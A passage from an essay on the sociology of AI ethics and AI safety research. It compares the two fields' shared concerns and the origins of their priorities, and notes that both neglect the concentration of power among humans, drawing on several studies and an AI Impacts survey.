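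Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven concerns shared by AI ethics and AI safety research: models nobody can interpret, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor information about data, changes between training and use, and malicious use. Researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same work. Those in ethics want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while those in safety want them so that they can prevent the failure. The language of safety papers has also moved closer to that of ethics papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

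The comparison somewhat exaggerates the founders' influence on safety. No conference is devoted only to AI safety, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took many of the safety papers from a list of organizations that includes MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Anthropic and Redwood. Researchers outside the listed organizations who studied dangerous AI were less likely to be counted.

### Different founders or different people?

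The simplest reading of this split is that different founders set different priorities. The topics have lasted even though the technology has changed. Ethics researchers began with software that scored loan applicants and recognized faces, and they still write mainly about discrimination now that the systems are chatbots and agents. They wrote little about malicious use before 2024, although people could misuse the older systems too.

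Another reading is that people sorted themselves between the two fields. People who think a small chance of extinction outweighs almost everything else have a reason to join AI safety, while those who think society owes most to the people AI is hurting now have a reason to join AI ethics, and may see AI safety as a distraction that takes money and attention from those people. Roytburg and Miller describe this objection as one of the two main obstacles to collaboration, along with engineers' complaint that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. People also sort by skill. In a survey of 93 researchers from both fields, Bo and colleagues found that those with technical specialties put less value on research with human subjects and collaborated less across disciplines.

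Sorting by values explains very well why one field studies extinction and the other discrimination, but it is much worse at explaining why both left out the concentration of power among humans. That subject ought to interest both people who care about injustice and people who care about permanent catastrophes. Yet none of the broad risk categories that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use for either field is about it, and AI-assisted coups appear only as an example under safety's "domain-specific risks". The categories come partly from earlier reviews, so some relevant papers may be filed under other headings. Still, if values had decided everything, at least one of the fields should have made the subject central, so a likelier explanation is that neither group of founders started with it.

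Most of the AI Impacts respondents had joined neither field, so their answers are the best available guide to which threats people outside both would choose. Of eleven scenarios, they ranked biased AI sixth and a catastrophe from badly set goals seventh. The two fields grew up around these concerns, but respondents ranked both below authoritarian control and engineered viruses.
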